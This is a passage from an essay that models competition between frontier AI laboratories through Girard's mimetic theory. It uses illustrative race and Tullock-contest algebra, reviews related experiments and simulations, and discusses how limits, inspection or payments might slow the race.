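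## What imitation adds to a race model

If Girard is right, a race changes what the racers want. Race models leave this out because they fix the value of the prize and the enmity between competitors before anyone moves. Adding it takes only a small change to the algebra. The two versions below show what would follow if imitation worked as Girard thought. They are invented illustrations, not published models of AI development, and nobody has measured their quantities.

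### Enmity that grows as rivals draw level

When teams know one another's capabilities in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is the same whether the rival is close or far behind, but Girard expected rivalry to be fiercest between near equals. The simplest way to write his view is

enmity = 1 − lead

The lead is a difference in capability, which exists before the teams choose their precautions, so the rest of the derivation stays as it was. The leader's safety is then

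lead ÷ (1 − lead)

With a lead of 0.1, enmity is 0.9 and the leader's safety is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, so the risk of disaster is about 89 per cent. If enmity were fixed at 0.5, safety would be 0.2 and the risk 80 per cent.

| Lead | Risk with enmity fixed at 0.5 | Enmity if it equals 1 − lead | Risk with that enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.9 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.8 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.7 | 57% |
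| 0.4 | 20% | 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 | 0% |

The main difference between the models is how fast safety falls as the rival catches up. The higher risks in the last column show little by themselves, since a fixed enmity of 0.9 would also give a risk of 89 per cent at a lead of 0.1. With fixed enmity, halving a small lead halves the leader's safety. If enmity rises as the lead shrinks, halving the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts safety from 0.67 to 0.25, a fall of more than 60 per cent. Anything that helps a follower catch up, such as distilling the leader's AI models, would then be more dangerous than the original model implies.

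In research on sports rivalries, a long history of close games predicted rivalry better than recent seasons did, which suggests a different rule. Suppose enmity starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.2 after each close contest, while the prize stays the same and the lead stays at 0.2. The leader is completely safe in the first contest, but the risk in the next four is 50, 67, 75 and 80 per cent. Anyone forecasting such a race would need to know the rivals' history with each other as well as their capabilities.

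Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmity above 1, but it would not increase the risk when capabilities are public. At enmity 1, the leader's safety already equals its lead. Even a runner-up that takes no precautions can only draw level, and higher enmity could not make it take fewer.

### A prize that grows with the rival's effort

Enmity concerns what a competitor feels about losing, whereas Girard's central claim is about what people want. The second illustration therefore changes the prize. In a contest that the economist Gordon Tullock described in 1980, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and nobody gets their spending back. If one rival spends x, the other spends y and the prize is worth V, the first can expect to gain

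V × x ÷ (x + y) − x

A rival should keep spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. If the prize is worth V, the rival spends x and its opponent spends y, that extra unit adds V × y ÷ (x + y)², which must equal 1. If the rivals are alike and both spend x, the condition becomes V ÷ 4x = 1, so each spends V/4. For a prize worth 1, each spends 0.25.

Now suppose each rival values the prize at 1 plus m times whatever the other spends, so that m measures how far one rival's effort makes the other want the prize more. Neither controls the other's spending, so the calculation is the same with 1 + mx in place of V:

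(1 + mx) ÷ 4x = 1

Each then spends 1 ÷ (4 − m).

| m | Each spends | Each now values the prize at | Expected gain at that value | Expected gain at the original value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −0.5 |

When m is above 2, the two rivals together spend more than the prize's original value. When m is 4 or more, their spending rises without limit, as arms do in Richardson's equations when two countries react too strongly to each other.

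The last two columns move in opposite directions. At m = 3, each rival loses an average of 0.5 when the prize is counted at its original value, but thinks it is gaining four times as much as it would without imitation. Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, these rivals don't think they would both be better off if both were careful.

This affects whether they would agree to a limit. If both spend x, each wins half the time and expects, by its own valuation,

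(1 + mx) ÷ 2 − x

When m is below 2, each rival's expected gain, as it sees it, rises as both spend less, so both would welcome a limit they could enforce. When m is above 2, that gain falls as both spend less, and they would refuse a limit even if inspection were free and perfect. At m = 3, for example, a spending cap of 0.25 would lower each rival's expected gain from 1 to 0.625. An explanation based on a fixed prize never predicts that equal rivals in this contest would refuse such a limit.

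Imitation also changes how rivals respond to escalation. With a fixed prize, a competitor whose rival doubles its spending from 0.25 to 0.5 should cut its own slightly, to about 0.21, because each unit now buys a smaller chance of winning. Sheremeta (2013) points out in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* that in the standard contest, a competitor should spend less than the equilibrium amount whether its rival spends more or less than that amount. But with imitation at m = 2, a competitor whose rival goes from 0.5 to 1 should raise its own spending from 0.5 to about 0.73. Raising spending in response to a rival's increase would therefore be good evidence of imitation if the real AI race worked like a Tullock contest. In a race that the biggest spender always wins, however, even a competitor with a fixed prize might have to match its rival.

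### Whether imitation only renames a parameter

A game theorist could reply that none of this needs Girard's theory. A payoff measures how much a player wants a result, whether the reason is money, spite, pride or affection. In *Network-Dependent Externalities in Contests*, Boosey and Brown (2022) analyse contests in which losers care who beat them, using a network to represent how much each player's win matters to each of the others. A hated rival is a strongly negative link in that network. On this view, m and enmity are ordinary preferences, and calling them mimetic doesn't add a prediction.

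*A generalized Tullock contest* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2010) supports this objection, because it had already derived the second illustration's formula for a situation without envy. In that version, the winner benefits from some of the loser's research, so the loser's spending makes winning more valuable. If the loser gets no such benefit, each company spends 1 ÷ (4 − m), where m is the size of this spillover. AI laboratories do learn from one another's research, so their total spending could not show which account was true. In the spillover version, companies would also be right to reject a limit at m = 3, because the research really would have made the prize bigger.

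Copying a rival's methods can lead to the same overspending, even if neither rival comes to value the prize more. Suppose both always value the prize at 1, each spends 0.25, and each copies whoever did better last time. One of them spends 0.35 by mistake. Its expected gain falls from 0.25 to 0.23, but its rival's falls further, to 0.17, so the rival copies the mistake. The bigger spender keeps coming out ahead until both spend 0.5 and their expected gain is zero, as happens at m = 2.

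Fernando Vega-Redondo proved a result of this kind in 1997 for companies deciding how much to produce, and Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended it to a class of games that includes contests for a prize. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that the result for producers fails in theory if their costs differ even slightly, but found that it still predicted behavior in experiments well. In the simulated market of *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*, companies that copy the most successful producer earn more than those that calculate their best reply, so this kind of imitation could spread through an industry.

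A model based only on incentives can also absorb a mimetic effect unnoticed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes, following a published scenario, that three racing laboratories would take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms every human scientist. At that speed, a month's delay would reduce accumulated danger by 8.3 points on the paper's measure. The laboratories' impatience and the fact that each bears only part of the danger would justify forgoing only 0.75 of those points. The paper attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership, and sets the strength of that contest at whatever value produces the assumed speed. If laboratories also wanted to beat a particular rival, the model would count that wish as part of the commercial prize, so its fit to a fast race is not evidence against imitation.

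The reply to the game theorist is that a rule for how a parameter changes does more than name it, because the rule can be wrong. The rule enmity = 1 − lead, for example, would be wrong if laboratories were most hostile to competitors far behind them. A similar rule in economics has passed a test. In the 2020 draft of their work on exclusion, Imas and Madarász described the value a person places on an object as their own taste for it plus a fraction, α, of the amount by which somebody else's unmet taste exceeds it. If a shirt is worth 2 to me for its own sake and 5 to you, and α is 0.5, then owning it is worth 3.5 to me as long as you have none.

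The published article, *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023), mostly calls this motive superiority-seeking instead of mimetic dominance, but the theory is largely unchanged. The article also reports two further experiments, in which the researchers sold prints of a painting online. In the first, people offered more for a print as the number of others whom the researchers might bar from buying it rose. This happened when they had heard that the others wanted the print more than they did, or had heard nothing about it, but not when they had heard that the others wanted it less. In the second, the median offer was 50% higher when 100 participants knew that 40 of them, chosen at random, would get no chance to buy. A parameter for enthusiasm alone could have been fitted to these results afterwards, but it would not have predicted the difference between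 the groups in the first experiment.

### Simulations based on Girard

Other researchers have put parts of Girard's theory into computer simulations. *Complex Mimetic Systems* argues that the theory suits this method because it covers both what motivates individuals and what happens to whole cultures. *Metamimetic Games* suggests that a modeller can represent Girard's kind of imitation, which comes before desire, as a rule that makes people conform to their neighbours' wishes, and cites work by Orléan from 1985 as an example.

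*The Leviathan model* (2012) is the most informative of these simulations because only some of its results matched Girard's predictions. Its simulated people adopt one another's opinions and are vain, traits that its creators compare to imitation and rivalry in Girard's theory. Some runs produced general distrust and others the absolute dominance of one individual, both of which the theory allows for. But no run produced a scapegoat whom everyone despised. The researchers concluded that, if this result held up, either they had misrepresented Girard's assumptions or he was wrong about what follows from them.

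*An agent-based model of scapegoating* (Paes, 2025) produces scapegoats only because its rules require them. Tension spreads between neighbours, and a person accuses somebody when they and all their neighbours have reached the tension limit. Once the accused exceed a tenth of the population, a rule expels one of them and discharges the group's tension. Without the rules for accusation, most of the population dies. This shows that expelling a victim would help a group if its tension worked this way, but it doesn't show that tension in real groups works this way. A later release includes data on eight episodes of online hostility, which could be used to test the model against evidence from outside the simulation.

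Two other papers use Girard to interpret or support models built on other ideas. *Utilitarian Beliefs in Social Networks* (2024) cites his account of scapegoats, alongside Freud's idea of projection, as psychological background to a model of how hatred arises. *An agent based force vector model of social influence* (2021) simulates a population that splits into opposing groups, then suggests two ways to view the result, one based on mimetic desire and the other on primitive parts of the brain. The simulation would run identically under either description, which is the kind of relabelling the game theorist complains about.

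None of these simulations is about a race to build a technology, so evidence that imitation plays a part in the AI race has to come from observing the laboratories.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

A laboratory that responds only to incentives should react the same way to two competitors that are equally capable and threaten the same customers. A rivalrous one would react more strongly to the competitor with which it has a history. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI looks like such a reaction, but he had donated to OpenAI and not to Google, so he could hardly have sued Google for the same reason. Product launches would provide more cases. A researcher could compare how soon a laboratory cut its prices or brought forward its own launch after different competitors launched similar AI models. But laboratories plan launches months ahead, so some that looked like quick replies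 would be coincidences.

It would also help to know whether a laboratory can accept a rival's safe success, which is what low enmity means. OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a safety-conscious competitor could have tested this, but nobody has called on OpenAI to keep it, and money could explain a refusal as well as rivalry could. One could separate the two explanations by studying a company that would profit if its competitor won. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so on financial grounds it should mind Anthropic's success less than OpenAI's. If Google minded Anthropic's success more, money would be a poor explanation. Friendly treatment would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic is also a customer of Google's data centres and Google has a commercial reason to treat it well.

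Information about a rival should calm a frightened laboratory, but the kind of information matters. News that the rival is far behind would reassure the leader under either explanation, and by the rule enmity = 1 − lead it would often reassure a rivalrous leader more. Proof that an equally capable rival is holding back would better distinguish the explanations, though Girard's theory allows two predictions about its effect. If competitors copy each other's effort, as in the second illustration, a laboratory responds more strongly to a rival's restraint than it would with a fixed prize. When the rival cuts its spending to 40 per cent of the equilibrium amount, the best reply is to spend 34 per cent less at m = 2, compared with 14 per cent less with a fixed prize. But if competitors copy each other's wishes, a rival's slowdown would not calm anyone if the rival clearly wanted to start again.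 Anyone testing Girard's theory needs to choose between these predictions before seeing the evidence.

No inspector trusted by rival laboratories has yet verified that a laboratory is holding back, so the best evidence of how rivals would respond comes from Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race game, in which players tended to match their opponent's moves. In a simulation of the same game, copying an opponent's last move can spread simply because it pays. The best strategy was to start with an unsafe move and then copy when the risk of a setback was moderate, and to start with a safe move and then copy when the risk was highest. Real laboratories could therefore match each other's restraint or haste without any change in what they want.

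Finally, one could check whether a laboratory keeps spending as the expected prize shrinks. In the Tullock contest with a fixed prize, spending should stop as soon as the prize is worth nothing. If m is 3 and each rival responds to what the other spent last time, spending falls gradually, from 1 to 0.73, then 0.54, then 0.39. Imitation of this kind keeps a race going for a while after the prize has become worthless, but not for ever. Girard's stronger claim, that rivals forget the object, requires a wish to win that doesn't depend on the prize.

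Some people want to win even when the prize is worth nothing. Sheremeta describes an experiment in which more than 40 per cent of participants paid to compete for a prize of zero, and those who paid more in that case also tended to pay more when the prize had value. In 28 of the 30 contest experiments he reviewed, participants spent significantly more than the theory predicts, and the median excess was 72 per cent. In a later experiment, about half of participants seemed to value winning itself, and two-thirds seemed to care about earning more than the others. The participants were not established rivals, so this is a taste for winning in general rather than the desire to beat a particular person that Girard describes.

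Part of the overspending is also error. In another experiment Sheremeta describes, four players competed for a prize of 120, and the theory predicted that each would spend 22.5. Players with 60 to spend averaged 29.3 and players with 40 averaged 21, close to the 30 and 20 they would have averaged by choosing at random. The prize was the same for both groups, so a desire to win can't easily explain why the players with 40 spent less than predicted.

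The AI laboratories have not faced this test, because the prize they expect has mostly been growing. A collapse in their market value would test them, but the result would be ambiguous because they would still have to pay for data centres they had already ordered, and because they compete largely with investors' money. Participants in contest experiments spend more when the experimenter gives them the money than when they have earned it.

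### Remedies for each explanation

If incentives drive the race, competitors need a limit that binds everyone and a way to check compliance. In the main scenario of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the racing laboratories face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Requiring each to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers this to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on the computing power used to make AI more capable, set at the level best for the laboratories jointly, lowers it to 4.1 per cent and extends the timeline from 18 months to 69. If only one laboratory adopts that limit, the others slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. These figures depend heavily on the scenario's assumptions, but the ranking of the policies is useful.

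Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, committing themselves to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so the paper predicts that it won't slow the race. The audits might still make each company's AI safer, and they would give the companies some practice at letting outsiders inspect their work.

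Competitors who want only the prize can also pay one another to stop. In experiments that Sheremeta reviews, one player could offer another a payment to avoid a contest, and pairs learned to settle this way even when the deal wasn't binding. Others agreed to toss a coin instead. When two players in a contest could talk to each other, they usually spent almost nothing on it.

Payments work less well between people who enjoy having what their rivals want but lack. Suppose a lead is worth 2 to the laboratory that has it and 5 to its competitor. Without imitation, any price between 2 and 5 would benefit both. If α is 0.5 in the formula of Imas and Madarász, the leader will not sell for less than 3.5, because it also enjoys having what its competitor wants. If α is 1, the competitor's eagerness, which would normally make a sale possible, raises the leader's lowest price to 5, and no deal can benefit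 both.

Rivalry that strong would call for the remedies Girard's theory suggests, starting with separation. In the first illustration, a lead of 0.5 removes the risk altogether. But a government that created such a lead by holding one laboratory back would be choosing the winner, and the winner might become very powerful. Laboratories could also adopt different goals, but this would be hard to keep up if they all still wanted AI that can do almost any task.

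The experiments also give a reason to doubt that distance reduces rivalry. Participants spent less when they could see photographs of their opponents, and the researchers think this made them feel closer and so more cooperative. Girard would expect closeness to make rivals fiercer. Seeing a stranger's photograph is very different from competing with a former colleague who took half the research team, so the finding is not conclusive. But it suggests that introducing people to their competitors may sometimes do more good than keeping them apart.

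Replacing the leaders would be quicker if the rivalry belongs to them personally, but it may not. Rivalries between university basketball teams outlast the players, who leave after a few years, so organisations can pass rivalries on. The remedy also relies on the idea that getting rid of one person will bring peace, which Girard spent much of his life warning against.

Inspection could make a mimetic race worse. Competitors who watch each other closely enough to catch cheating also see what the others are spending and building, and if m is large, this makes them want the prize more. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because people also respond to rivals they only imagine. Stendhal's mayor raised his bid for a tutor because he believed in a rival offer that didn't exist. An independent inspector could reduce both dangers by reporting only whether each laboratory had kept to the limit.

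That arrangement would suit laboratories driven by incentives or by moderate imitation, since both kinds would gain from a limit. The companies' proposals for a coordinated slowdown suggest that they are closer to these cases than to the one in which m is above 2. But proposing a limit is easy, and they have not yet had to accept one. If they turned down a limit that they could check, distrust of the inspector or a real belief in the value of faster research might explain the refusal just as well as rivalry would. Governments that still wanted a slower race would then have to impose the limit themselves.
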